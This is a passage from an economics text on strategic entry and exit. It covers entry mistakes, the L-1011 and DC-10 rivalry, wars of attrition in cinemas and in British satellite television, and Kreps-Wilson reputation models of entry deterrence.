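Larger changes in the number of firms take longer. Going from ten firms to two takes 3.44 periods on average, and going from two to ten takes 5.95 periods with 22 candidates and 7.02 with 42.

Kultti and Ylä-Nikkilä conclude that firms leave too slowly and that the value created can be negative while they do. Their measure subtracts the firms' costs from consumer surplus but leaves out the money that consumers pay the firms. With that revenue included, shrinking from five firms to two creates a little value, though much less than the new equilibrium would, and growing from two to five loses almost nothing. Shrinking from ten firms to two still creates negative value, about −0.07, because ten firms pay the higher cost in the first period.

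The times also depend on the rule that if the number of firms in the market is off by even one, every firm draws again, including those that have just entered successfully. Kultti and Ylä-Nikkilä point out that successful entrants could instead stay while only the others draw again. Entry is slower than exit largely because Kultti and Ylä-Nikkilä assume that many more firms take part in entry than in exit.

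### Slow observation and slow investment

In *Entry Mistakes* (Cabral, 1997), an entry mistake is entry by more firms than the market can sustain, or spending on entry that turns out to be unnecessary. The paper describes two ways this can happen. In the first, called grab-the-dollar entry, firms learn of each other's decisions only after a delay, so both may commit before either knows about the other. In the second, each firm can see what the other is doing, but entry takes a long time to complete. Both keep investing in the hope that the other will give up, as in a war of attrition, where both sides lose money until one quits.

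Firms are too eager to enter if their probability of entry is higher than the shared probability that would maximise average total surplus. A single case of both firms entering a market with room for one doesn't show this. Since the firms can't coordinate, a lower probability of entry would make such mistakes less common but would also leave the market empty more often.

| How two entrants would compete | Probability of entry in equilibrium | Probability that maximises total surplus |
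|---|---|---|
| Perfect cartel | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Cournot (outputs) | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Bertrand (prices, identical products) | 0.33 | 0.83 |

The figures match the pattern Cabral finds in both models, in which firms have too much incentive to enter if two firms would earn high profits and too little if they would earn low profits. Customers get no benefit from the second entry cost if the firms form a cartel, but they benefit a great deal under Bertrand competition, where the firms keep none of the gain.

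Cabral finds that when the entry cost is high, firms have too little incentive to enter in the grab-the-dollar model. In the Cournot example with an entry cost of 850, each firm enters with probability 0.1, although 0.45 would be best. In the war-of-attrition model, a high cost instead leads to too much entry. A plausible reason is that a firm investing in stages risks only the next stage each time it decides to continue, so a high total cost deters it less.

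### The L-1011 and the DC-10

Cabral uses the wide-body aircraft industry of the late 1960s to support the assumptions of both models. Cabral and Kretschmer (2001) describe the case in detail in *Competition in the Wide-Body Aircraft Market*. In 1965 Boeing agreed to build the very large 747 for PanAm. A few days later American Airlines proposed to the manufacturers an aircraft smaller than the 747 but larger than existing ones. Boeing was busy, which left Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas as the possible builders.

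Lockheed moved first. It had invested heavily in a supersonic airliner, and when that project's prospects faded, it transferred the staff to the new aircraft, later called the L-1011. It also hired one of Boeing's senior engineers, which made its intentions more credible. The industry thought there was probably room for only two manufacturers, including Boeing. Three months later, McDonnell Douglas nevertheless decided to build a competing aircraft, the DC-10.

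Dividing the market was especially damaging because production costs fell as a manufacturer built more aircraft. Both manufacturers expected to sell their aircraft for $15 million to $17 million each. The first would cost about $100 million to produce, and the cost would fall by roughly 23 per cent with each doubling of total output, reaching $15.5 million at the 150th. Each sale one manufacturer won therefore also delayed the point when the other could build an aircraft for less than its price.

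The commitments came in this order:

- **September 1967:** Both companies sent specific designs to the main airlines, a few weeks apart. The aircraft were similar in size, range and running costs.
- **February 1968:** They submitted their first bids, which were reportedly within $200,000 of each other. On 19 February American Airlines announced that it would buy the DC-10.
- **The following weeks:** Lockheed won the next three large orders with aggressive marketing.
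- **April 1968:** United Airlines ordered the DC-10.

McDonnell Douglas could still have withdrawn before United's order, because its contract with American let it cancel if two other airlines had not ordered the DC-10 within ninety days. Lockheed also had a chance to win United, which wanted General Electric engines instead of the Rolls-Royce engines in Lockheed's earlier orders, but it turned down a proposal to offer them on the L-1011. Cabral and Kretschmer suggest that Lockheed may have thought it had already won, since few airlines would want an aircraft that its maker might abandon. If so, Lockheed refused a costly concession because it expected McDonnell Douglas to yield, and the refusal helped keep McDonnell Douglas in the market.

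Both companies went on to make huge losses, though it is hard to tell how much of this was due to double entry. Rolls-Royce went into receivership while developing the L-1011's engine, and in 1971 Lockheed needed a government loan guarantee. Airlines cancelled many orders in the early 1970s, the European manufacturer Airbus entered the market, and a DC-10 crash near Paris in 1974 killed more than 300 people. But the rivalry left both companies less able to absorb such shocks. When Lockheed's orders fell, it had to cut production, and its unit costs rose as it lost experienced workers.

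The case of Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas fits slow investment better than slow observation. McDonnell Douglas knew about Lockheed's project when it started its own, and each company could track the orders the other received. Both kept going because neither had won the market yet.

### Do firms toss coins?

If mixed strategies require firms to randomise on purpose, they describe business poorly. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas did not decide at random whether to enter. Managers study costs and forecasts, and would struggle to justify a random choice to their shareholders.

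In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi explained why a firm's decision whether to enter can look random to its rival. Each firm makes a definite choice based on something it knows about its own payoffs. The rival doesn't have that information, so it can't predict the choice and has to treat it as random. Economists call this explanation purification.

Elberfeld and Wolfstetter work this out for entry costs, and their method carries over to the Cournot example. Suppose each firm's entry cost is 600 plus an extra amount that only the firm knows, with all amounts between 0 and 100 equally likely. A firm enters if its extra cost is below some cut-off. With a cut-off of 50, neither firm randomises, but each expects its rival to enter with probability 0.5. Entering is then worth 300 − 500 × 0.5 = 50 before the extra cost, so a firm should enter if its extra cost is below 50 and stay out if it is above.

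If each firm's private extra cost is at most 10, a firm enters when its extra cost is below about 5.9, which happens with probability 0.588. If the maximum extra cost is 1, the probability of entry is 0.599. As the maximum shrinks towards zero, this probability approaches 0.6, as in the mixed equilibrium.

This removes the need for firms to flip coins, but it doesn't show that they will play the mixed equilibrium. The two pure equilibria also survive small private differences. If B is sure that A will enter, B stays out whatever its extra cost, and A then enters whatever its own extra cost. Purification also assumes that the firms' costs are independent, but two aircraft makers that pay similar wages and buy from the same suppliers can learn something about each other's costs from their own.

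The idea has proved useful in computing models of whole industries. Economists often use a framework that Richard Ericson and Ariel Pakes published in 1995, in which firms invest, enter and leave over time. Doraszelski and Satterthwaite (2003) show in *Foundations of Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics* that this framework has no guaranteed equilibrium unless firms can randomise over entry and exit, which existing computer methods could not handle. They solve the problem by giving each firm a set-up cost or a scrap value (what it would recover by closing down) that only that firm knows. Each firm can then make a definite decision that looks random to its rivals.

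### When both firms wait

If the second entrant has an advantage, for example because it can learn from the pioneer's mistakes, the danger is that both firms wait rather than that both rush in. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, study a market that can support two firms but in which the follower pays a lower entry cost than the leader, so each firm would like the other to enter first. This also has the structure of chicken, except that the aggressive action is to wait and the firm that enters first yields.

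Suppose the leader pays 600 to enter and the follower 400, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and each firm earns 50 a year once both are in the market. The follower enters as soon as the leader has, so the leader is never a monopolist. A firm that waits a year gives up 50 in profit but saves 30 in interest on the 600, so waiting costs it 20. If its rival enters first, it saves 200 on the entry cost. It is therefore indifferent between leading and waiting when the rival's chance of entering is 20/200, or about 10 per cent a year. If both firms enter at that rate, the market stays empty for five years on average, although both could have made money from the beginning.

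The delay eliminates the advantage of being second. If one firm led at once, the leader would be worth 400 and the follower 600, but in the mixed equilibrium each is worth 400. In Dai and colleagues' model, profits fluctuate, which gives firms another reason to wait, because better information may arrive before they commit.

A leader may also have the market to itself for a while. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023) covers both this advantage and the advantage of moving second. In its model, stronger demand can make entry less likely. When demand is moderate, half the market is too small to attract the follower straight away, so a leader may be willing to enter because it can expect some time as a monopolist. When demand is somewhat higher, the follower would arrive sooner, so both firms prefer to wait. They start to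 enter again only when demand is so high that waiting becomes too expensive.

Dai and colleagues cite the ulcer drug Zantac as a successful second mover, along with research that found second-mover advantages in oil and gas. Zantac's success is evidence that moving second can be profitable, but a single successful drug can't confirm the theory's other prediction, that firms delay in the hope of moving second.

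## How long do two firms fight at a loss?

Two firms in a market with room for only one may fight a war of attrition, in which both lose money every month until one leaves. This is a game of chicken played over time. Staying is the aggressive action, leaving is yielding, and a firm that stays today faces the same choice tomorrow. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and economists later applied it to price wars and declining industries.

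### The exit rate

Suppose firms A and B each lose 10 a month while both stay. A firm that leaves earns nothing afterwards, and its rival gets the market to itself, which is worth 200. Neither firm can recover its past losses, so A only needs to weigh the cost of staying a little longer against the chance that B will leave in that time and A will gain the 200.

Let h be the monthly rate at which B gives up, so that B leaves within a short time dt with probability h·dt. Staying that long costs A 10·dt and wins it 200 with probability h·dt. A is willing to randomise between staying and leaving only if the two are equal:

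200h = 10, so h = 10/200 = 0.05.

A firm is indifferent between staying and leaving when the rival's exit rate times the prize equals the firm's running loss. Here, A should stay if it thinks B's exit rate is above 5 per cent a month, and leave now if it thinks the rate is and will remain below that. The same calculation applies to B, so in the mixed equilibrium each firm leaves at a rate of 5 per cent a month.

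The fight ends when either firm leaves, which happens at a rate of 10 per cent a month, so it lasts 10 months on average. Each firm loses 100 on average, and together they lose 200, the whole value of the prize. This is complete rent dissipation, as in the game of grab the dollar. Each firm wins half the time, so its winnings average 100, just enough to cover its average losses.

Some fights last much longer than the average. The probability that a fight is still going after t months is e^(−0.1t), so half end within seven months, but about 14 per cent last more than 20 months. By that time each firm has lost more than the market is worth. These losses don't make either firm quicker to leave, because each faces the same choice as on the first day, and the fight will last another 10 months on average.

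Fights can last very long when a monopoly is valuable. In the version of the entry example with a yearly upkeep cost of 600, two firms lose 200 a year each and a firm alone earns 300 a year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a permanent monopoly is worth 6,000. Each firm then leaves at a rate of 200/6,000, or about 3.3 per cent a year. The fight ends when either firm leaves, so it lasts 15 years on average.

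Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, derive the exit rate when losses and prizes change over time. At each date, a firm's exit rate equals its rival's running loss divided by what the rival would gain if the firm left then. Suppose each firm loses 10 a month while both stay, the market will close in 20 months, and a firm alone earns 10 a month until it closes. The prize falls from 200 at the start to 100 after ten months, so each firm's exit rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent a month. The average fight now lasts just under seven months.

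When the firms' losses differ, the formula has the odd result that the firm with the larger loss wins more often. If B loses 15 a month and A still loses 10, A must leave at a rate of 7.5 per cent a month to keep B indifferent between staying and leaving, while B leaves at only 5 per cent. B therefore wins 60 per cent of the fights. The mixed equilibrium of the entry game had the same defect, since the firm with the higher entry cost entered more often.

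### Equilibria without a fight

The war of attrition also has pure equilibria in which one firm leaves at once. If A is sure that B will hold out for at least 20 months, outlasting B would cost A at least 200, so A should leave on the first day. B stays because it expects A to leave. Neither firm loses anything, and B gets the whole 200. In the matching equilibrium, B leaves on the first day and A gets the 200.

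For these expectations to be credible, B must still want to stay if A unexpectedly remains on the second day. It will if it then thinks A will leave on the third. Hendricks and colleagues find that an equilibrium of this kind, in which the firms would actually carry out their plans, exists in any application of interest.

There are also equilibria in between, in which one firm leaves at once with some probability. If it stays, each firm then leaves at the usual rate of 5 per cent a month. The two firms can't both have a chance of leaving at once, because each would gain by waiting a moment to see whether the other had gone.

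| Chance that A leaves at once | A's expected profit | B's expected profit | Average combined losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 40% | 0 | 80 | 120 |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 0 |

The simple model therefore allows anything from no fight to one that uses up the entire prize. Economists have tried to narrow this range by changing the assumptions about what each firm knows of its rival or how the market develops.

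### When each firm knows only its own costs

*A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) models two firms that each know their own cost but not their rival's. There is some chance that a firm's cost is low enough for it to stay forever, even if its rival never leaves. In the model's only equilibrium, a firm becomes steadily more pessimistic about outlasting its rival the longer the rival stays.

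Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, give a simple numerical example. Each firm takes in 100 a second while both are in the market, and 400 a second once it is alone. Its cost per second is equally likely to be anything from 95 to 405. Each second there is a 1 per cent chance that the market will close, so a steady income is worth about 100 times its amount per second. A firm with a cost above 400 leaves at once, and one with a cost below 100 never leaves. A firm in between plans when to give up, and the higher its cost, the earlier it plans to leave.

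Suppose the firms giving up at this moment are those with cost C. A rival that is still in the market must have a cost between 95 and C. If the cut-off C is falling by s per second, the rival leaves in the next second with probability s/(C − 95). Winning is worth 100(400 − C) to a firm with cost C, and another second of fighting costs it C − 100. It is ready to leave when

[s/(C − 95)] × 100(400 − C) = C − 100.

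This determines how fast the cut-off falls, and therefore when each type of firm leaves. The last column repeats the calculation for costs between 40 and 460.

| Firm's cost per second | Planned exit, costs from 95 to 405 | Planned exit, costs from 40 to 460 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 250 | 30 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 200 | 87 seconds | 63 seconds |

With the narrower range of costs, a firm whose rival is still there after 30 seconds knows that the rival's cost is below 250, and after 87 seconds that it is below 200. Firms exit sooner with the wider range because the rival is more likely to be one that will never leave. The chance of this is about 14 per cent with the wider range and under 2 per cent with the narrower one.

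The less efficient firm always leaves first in this equilibrium, whereas in the mixed equilibrium with known costs the firm with the larger losses usually wins. Firms still waste money, because a firm with a cost of 200 may fight for more than a minute before it learns that its rival is stronger.

The chance that B's cost is very low also rules out the equilibrium in which everyone expects B to leave at once. If B stayed for even a moment, A would conclude that B's cost was low enough to make staying for ever worthwhile, and A would leave. B would then also stay if its cost were somewhat higher, to pass for a low-cost firm, so the expectation that B leaves at once would be wrong. By fighting on, each firm in effect protects its reputation for being able to stay.

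### Who leaves a shrinking market first?

If both firms can see that the market is dying, their sizes can determine which one leaves first, even without hidden costs. Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985), in *Exit*, study firms of different sizes with identical unit costs and find a single equilibrium, in which the larger firm leaves first.

Suppose A's plant makes 30 units a month and B's makes 20. Each plant must run at full capacity or close. Each unit earns a − Q after all costs, where Q is the firms' total monthly output and a starts at 60 and falls by 1 each month. Together the plants make 50 units, so both firms lose money after month 10. Alone, A could make a profit until month 30 and B until month 40.

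The firms can reason backwards from the end. A will leave by month 30 even if it is alone. B could earn 1,000 in the following ten months, so from about month 27 it would rather bear its losses than leave. A can work this out, so it has no reason to stay beyond month 27. B's monopoly would then start earlier and be worth more, so B would be willing to bear its losses from about month 22. Repeating the reasoning once more moves this date back to month 10. A therefore leaves as soon as the two plants start to lose money, and there is no fight. This happens even though A would have earned 6,000 if B had left instead.

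Large firms often have lower costs, which could reverse the order of exit, but only if A's cost were more than 10 a unit below B's. That is as much as B's entire margin at the start. With an advantage of 5 a unit, A could make a profit alone only until month 35 and would still leave first. Ghemawat and Nalebuff's numerical examples also suggest that the necessary advantage may be surprisingly large.

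*The Devolution of Declining Industries* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1990) models firms that can close capacity gradually. In the model, large firms shrink first, until they are the size of their smaller rivals. Closing one unit of capacity raises the price of the output from the remaining units. A firm with 30 units gains more from this than a firm with 20, because it earns the higher price on 29 remaining units rather than 19.

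Data on 30 chemical products partly support this theory. Lieberman (1990), in *Exit from Declining Industries*, found that small plants closed more often and that most of the firms that left were small, as expected if large plants were cheaper to run. But among plants of the same size, those belonging to large multi-plant firms were more likely to close. This fits the model of gradual cuts better than the prediction that the largest firm leaves altogether.

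### Would firms with no secrets fight?

Economists disagree about whether two firms that know everything about each other would fight at all. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021) argue in *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information* that such firms would not fight if market conditions fluctuate randomly and one firm would recover more than the other by leaving. Their analysis uses Markov perfect equilibria, in which a firm's action depends only on the current state of the market.

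Suppose A could sell its assets for 90 and B could sell its assets for 100. If A were certain that B would never leave, it would stay until an index of demand fell to 50. B gains more by selling, so it would leave at 52 if it were certain that A would never leave. Georgiadis and colleagues show that in a mixed equilibrium each firm randomises between staying and leaving only when the index is below its own exit level. They also show that both firms must randomise in the same conditions, since each accepts losses only because the other might leave. These two requirements conflict between 50 and 52, so no mixed equilibrium exists, however small the difference between the firms.

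The pure equilibria remain. In one, B leaves when the index reaches 52. If the firms are similar enough, there is another in which A leaves at 50. A firm may still run at a loss for a while in these equilibria, but it does so because it hopes demand will recover, and it would do the same if its rival were certain to stay.

Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2023), in *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, found mixed equilibria that this argument leaves out. Georgiadis and colleagues let a firm randomise only by leaving at some rate across a range of conditions. In the new equilibrium, A randomises between staying and leaving only when the index is exactly 50, and B leaves for certain if the index falls to some lower level, such as 45. B stays through worse conditions than it otherwise would, because A may leave each time the index returns to 50. Such a fight can occur between firms whose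 exit values differ moderately.

Décamps and colleagues also predict that the two firms' share prices move in opposite directions during the fight. When the index touches 50, A's shares fall to the value of its assets while B's reach a peak. B's shares then jump if A leaves and fall back if it stays. In the older equilibrium for identical firms, both share prices stay flat at the value of the assets, which Décamps and colleagues consider unlikely to match real data.

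Their result restores the possibility of fighting, but it doesn't establish which equilibrium firms should expect, and they acknowledge that it adds to the number of equilibria. Other models reduce that number to one by assuming a small chance that a firm never leaves. According to Georgiadis and colleagues, David Myatt showed in 2005 that this single equilibrium still holds under other small changes of a similar kind. In Myatt's *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, the firm that both sides think is weaker gives up immediately. On this view, long fights are most likely between firms that look alike from outside but have hidden differences.

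### A laboratory test

Oprea and colleagues tested Fudenberg and Tirole's model with the numbers in the table of exit times. They recruited 190 subjects at two American universities. Each subject played 20 rounds, with a new partner and a new cost every round. This made 1,900 contests between pairs, which the researchers count as 3,800 wars of attrition, one for each subject in each round. Subjects saw only their own cost and could leave the market at any second by pressing a button.

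The main analysis covers only contests in the last ten rounds that continued long enough for the predicted exit to occur. The higher-cost subject left first in 76 per cent of these contests and the lower-cost subject in 18 per cent. The other 6 per cent ended before anyone left. When the two costs were far apart, the higher-cost subject left first almost every time.

This pattern alone is weak support for the theory, since any rule of thumb that makes people with higher costs leave sooner would produce it. The exit times are a stricter test. The median difference between actual and predicted times was zero, even though subjects presumably weren't solving differential equations. Fights also ended sooner when costs came from the wider range, as the model predicts.

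In half the sessions, Oprea and colleagues described the cost of staying as a loss, and in the other half as income the subject could earn by leaving. People who dislike losses more than they like equal gains should leave sooner in the first case, but the researchers found no significant difference.

The experiment couldn't show how the lowest-cost subjects would have behaved in a long fight, because their rivals usually left first. Subjects in the loss sessions also started with enough money for a typical fight, and only three ran out. But real firms may have to leave because their lenders lose patience.

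Theories that assume full information have done worse in the laboratory. Oprea and colleagues cite a three-player experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman in which the one player who should give in, according to theory, did so only 41 per cent of the time.

### Cinemas and television

Takahashi gives the American bookseller Borders as a possible example of a war of attrition outside the laboratory. Borders lost money from 2006 until its bankruptcy in 2011, but it still had 511 superstores in 2009, down from 528 in 2005. Its rival Barnes & Noble stood to take over much of its trade. One case isn't enough to tell a fight from a slow reaction to falling demand, so *Estimating a War of Attrition* (Takahashi 2013) uses data from American cinemas between 1949 and 1955.

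Fewer than one in ten American households had a television in 1950, and almost 90 per cent had one by 1960. The number of indoor cinemas fell by 35 per cent in the decade from the end of the 1940s. Nearly all these cinemas had a single screen and mostly fixed costs, so they could only stay open or close rather than shrink.

Takahashi extended Fudenberg and Tirole's model to more than two firms and applied it to counties with at most ten cinemas. Closures in counties with one cinema show how television reduced profits when there was no rival to outlast. The number of cinemas in each county before the decline shows how much competition reduced profits. Takahashi then compared the estimated closures with two hypothetical cases. In one, cinemas close at the times that maximise their joint profit. In the other, they know each other's costs, and each closes as soon as it can't cover its own costs.

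| Delay in closing | Average, in years |
|---|---|
| Total, compared with the closures that maximise joint profit | 2.68 |
| Part due to competition between cinemas | 2.58 |
| Part due to uncertainty about rivals' costs | 0.10 |
| Delay due to uncertainty, in counties with two cinemas | 0.15 |
| Delay due to uncertainty, if demand had stayed constant | 1.06 |

The published version, Takahashi (2015), reports the same average delay of 2.7 years. Only the part due to uncertainty measures how long cinemas stayed open at a loss in the hope of outlasting a rival. It averages about five weeks, or eight weeks where there were two cinemas. The rest arises because each cinema considers its own profit rather than their joint profit. If two cinemas each earn 10 and one alone would earn 30, closing one would raise their joint profit, but neither has any reason to close.

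The total delay cost the cinemas 4.9 per cent of their combined profits in the median county, and uncertainty accounted for less than a twentieth of that loss. The fights were short partly because demand was falling, which made winning less valuable and waiting more expensive. If demand had been constant, the delay due to uncertainty would have been more than ten times as long.

These estimates depend heavily on the model. The yearbooks behind the data record cinemas only year by year, so they cannot show a five-week delay. Takahashi also assumes that cinemas with no private information would never fight. The method could not separately identify fights of the kind that Décamps and colleagues describe, if any took place.

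### Sky and British Satellite Broadcasting

Britain's first two satellite television companies fought a much more expensive contest. Rupert Murdoch's Sky Television began broadcasting in February 1989. Its rival, British Satellite Broadcasting (BSB), launched its service in April 1990 after a long technical delay. The two systems needed different dishes, so few households were likely to pay for both. According to Terra Media's *British Satellite Broadcasting*, the two companies' competition for Hollywood films sharply pushed up the price of the rights.

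Both companies said they would hold out. The Christian Science Monitor's *British Rivals Fight 'Star Wars'* (March 1990) reported that Sky was losing an estimated $5 million a week and that Murdoch was prepared to bear losses for five years. BSB had $2.15 billion of backing, and its chief executive, Anthony Simonds-Gooding, spoke of its "huge resources". Such statements are weak evidence of what either side expected, because a firm in a war of attrition gains if its rival believes it will never leave.

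By the autumn, the two companies were losing a combined £11 million a week, according to The Media Leader's *BSkyB* (1991). BSB had lost more than £1 billion in total (Kruger, 1991, *Simonds-Gooding's Brief Orbit*) and was struggling to arrange its next round of finance. Sky had far more customers. Of the about 1.2 million homes that received satellite television directly, only 175,000 had BSB's equipment. But Murdoch was also in difficulty. Sky's parent company, News Corporation, came close to breaking the terms of its bank loans, according to openDemocracy.

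The companies merged on 2 November 1990, six months after BSB's satellite launch. The two sides owned the new company, British Sky Broadcasting, equally, but Murdoch controlled it. Ten days later, the government minister Earl Ferrers told the House of Lords that both companies had been in trouble and might have gone bust (Hansard, 1990).

Firms can also end the fight by merging, an option the basic war of attrition leaves out. In the example with a prize of 200, firms that merged on the first day would share the whole 200, while in the mixed equilibrium they gain nothing on average. They may still fight first, because each hopes the other will run short of money and accept worse terms. The business strategy writer Rita McGrath later compared Sky and BSB with the American satellite radio companies XM and Sirius, which also announced a merger after a long and costly contest.

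A year after the British merger, weekly losses had fallen to about £1.5 million, The Media Leader reported. Nine channels had become five and the two firms had stopped their costly advertising against each other, so much of the earlier loss was probably due to duplication. But growth in the number of viewers also helped, and a single company would have had heavy start-up costs too. An analyst in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite TV Company in U.K. Faces Hurdles* (1991) thought there had been too few subscribers to support both services. Even with a near-monopoly of subscription television, the merged company had debts of more than £1.3 billion and did not expect significant profits before 1994.

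## Can an incumbent deter entry by its reputation?

Sky and BSB fought over a single market. A firm that sells in many markets has another reason to start a price war, because a fight with one entrant may discourage others. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, mention the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble took its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States, where it competed with Maxwell House. The wars may have been central to the company's decision not to enter New York City. For a long time, though, economists could not explain why an entrant should expect a second fight after seeing the first.

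### The chain-store game

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a chain with a branch in each of several towns. One town at a time, a different firm decides whether to open a rival shop. If the firm enters, the chain either accommodates it or fights. Every firm that decides later sees what happened.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, describe the payoffs with two numbers, a and b. The incumbent gains a, which is more than 1, by keeping a town to itself instead of sharing it. The entrant gains b, which is between 0 and 1, by entering if the incumbent accommodates it. A fight lowers each firm's payoff by 1 compared with accommodation.

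| | Entrant | Incumbent | Entrant, in the entry example | Incumbent, in the entry example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a | 0 | 900 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | b | 0 | 50 | 400 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | b − 1 | −1 | −350 | 0 |

The last two columns are for the earlier example of a firm that would pay 350 to enter and fears a price war. The incumbent has already paid its own entry cost. If we count 400 as one unit and set the incumbent's profit from sharing to zero, then a = 1.25 and b = 1/8. b is also the entrant's belief threshold, so the entrant should stay out if it thinks the chance of a fight is above one in eight.

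The entry game in a single town has two pure Nash equilibria, and as in chicken, a different firm yields in each. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the incumbent plans to fight any entrant and the entrant stays out. Neither firm gains by switching alone in the second equilibrium, since the entrant would lose 350 by entering and the incumbent's plan costs nothing while nobody enters.

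The second equilibrium depends on a threat that the incumbent would not carry out, because after entry it earns 0 by fighting and 400 by accommodating. According to Econlib, Selten introduced the stricter requirement of subgame perfection in 1965 to rule out such equilibria. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onward. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies are also an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players never reach. In the subgame that starts after entry, the incumbent accommodates, so only the first equilibrium is subgame perfect.

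*Reputation and Repeated Games* works through the case of a chain with 20 towns, which has no reason to fight early entrants to deter later ones, though doing so seems natural. In the last town there are no later entrants to deter, so the chain accommodates, whatever it did before. In the nineteenth, a fight could not change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain accommodates there too. The same argument then applies to the eighteenth, and so on back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts point out the strange implication that even if the chain has fought every entrant so far, the next one should still be sure that the chain will accommodate it. The argument works for any number of towns, as long as there is a last one to start from. With an endless series of towns, fighting can be part of an equilibrium, but so can many other patterns.

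Selten called this the chain-store paradox because the reasoning seemed sound but its conclusion did not match how he thought people would plausibly play. He concluded that explaining real behaviour needed a theory of limited rationality.

### A small doubt about the incumbent

Kreps and Wilson kept the players fully rational and changed what the entrants know. Suppose entrants think there is a small probability p that the incumbent is tough, meaning that it gains from fighting and always fights. It might have unusual costs or enjoy fighting. Otherwise it is an ordinary incumbent with the payoffs in the table. Only the incumbent knows which type it is.

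We number the entrants backwards, so that entrant 1 is the last and entrant n moves when n are left. An ordinary incumbent has no reason to fight entrant 1, so the chance of a fight is p. Entrant 1 stays out if p is above b.

With two entrants left, an ordinary incumbent is certain to fight if p is above b. Fighting costs it 1 but preserves a reputation that will keep entrant 1 out, which is worth a.

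If p is below b, an ordinary incumbent randomises between fighting entrant 2 and accommodating it. If it always fought, a fight would give entrant 1 no information, p would stay below b, and entrant 1 would come in anyway, so the fight would be wasted. If it always accommodated, a fight would prove that the incumbent was tough, so an ordinary one could gain a by fighting once at a cost of 1. The ordinary incumbent therefore fights just often enough that a fight raises p to exactly b, where entrant 1 is indifferent.

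Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how often that is. After a fight, the probability that the incumbent is tough is p divided by the overall chance of a fight. For this to equal b, the overall chance must be p/b. Entrant 2 stays out if p/b is above its threshold b, which means p is above b².

The same steps work for any number of entrants. With n left, the chance of a fight is p/bⁿ⁻¹, or certainty if that ratio is more than 1, and entrant n stays out if

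p > bⁿ.

Because b is less than 1, bⁿ shrinks quickly as n grows, so even a slight doubt is enough to keep out an entrant that many others will follow.

Kreps and Wilson work through the case in which p starts at 1/10 and b is 1/2.

| Entrants left | Threshold, (1/2)ⁿ | Probability that the incumbent is tough | Chance of a fight if the entrant enters | What the entrant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
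| 5 or more | 0.031 or less | 0.10 | 100% | Stays out |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.10 | 80% | Stays out |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 40% | Enters |
| 2, after one fight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | Randomises |
| 1, after two fights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | Randomises |

Entrant 3 is the first to enter. If the incumbent accommodates, everyone knows that it is ordinary, and entrants 2 and 1 both come in. If it fights, its reputation rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and entrant 2 is indifferent and stays out with probability 1/a. An ordinary incumbent therefore loses 1 by fighting entrant 3 but has a 1/a chance of gaining a, so it is willing to randomise. If entrant 2 stays out, nobody learns anything new about the incumbent, so its reputation stays at 0.25, which is too low to deter entrant 1.

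With 20 towns and a = 2, the first 17 entrants stay out and an ordinary incumbent expects to earn 34 in all. If entrants were certain it was ordinary, it would earn nothing. It earns the 34 without fighting, so the absence of price wars doesn't show that the fear of them has no effect.

The doubt can be much smaller than 1/10 and still deter entry. In the entry example, where b is 1/8, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the incumbent is tough keeps out the first 17 of 20 entrants, because (1/8)⁴ is about 1 in 4,000. Each would have cost the incumbent 500 by entering, so the doubt is worth 8,500 to it. When b is 1/2, the same doubt keeps out all but the last nine.

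Kreps and Wilson find that the result survives several changes to the model. An incumbent that cares less about future profits still fights early entrants, unless it values next period's profit at less than 1/(a + 1) of this period's, or one third when a is 2. Deterrence can also work when every entrant knows that the incumbent is ordinary, as long as they are unsure whether the others know it.

The equilibrium depends on how entrants interpret a fight. Suppose there are two entrants, b is 1/2 and the incumbent is tough with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, entrant 2 enters and even a tough incumbent accommodates it, because entrant 1 would take a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson exclude this equilibrium by assuming that a fight never lowers the incumbent's reputation. Under that assumption, the equilibrium outcome is unique except at a few borderline values of p.

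### When both firms have a reputation to protect

An entrant may also be tough, meaning that it gains from being in the market even during a price war. Kreps and Wilson study one incumbent that faces the same entrant repeatedly, with each unsure whether the other is tough. They call this a game of "chicken". An incumbent that accommodates once reveals that it is ordinary and has to share the market from then on. An entrant that stays out once reveals that it is ordinary, and the incumbent's reputation then keeps it out until almost the end of the game. Two ordinary firms therefore fight a war of attrition, each pretending to be tough.

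Let p be the probability that the incumbent is tough and q the probability that the entrant is. Here the payoffs in the table are monthly rates, and t is the number of months left. During a fight, an ordinary incumbent loses 1 a month and an ordinary entrant loses 1 − b. If the entrant gives in, the incumbent gains a·t over the remaining time. If the incumbent gives in, the entrant gains b·t.

As in the simple war of attrition, each firm's exit rate equals its rival's running loss divided by the rival's prize. The entrant's rate is 1/(at) and the incumbent's is (1 − b)/(bt). Each is the rate the rival expects, allowing for the possibility that the firm is tough and never gives in.

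By Bayes' rule, a firm that holds out gains reputation at the same rate at which its rival expected it to give in. If there was a 2 per cent chance that the entrant would leave this month and it stays, q rises by about 2 per cent of its value. So q grows at the rate 1/(at) and p at the rate (1 − b)/(bt). Dividing one by the other removes t:

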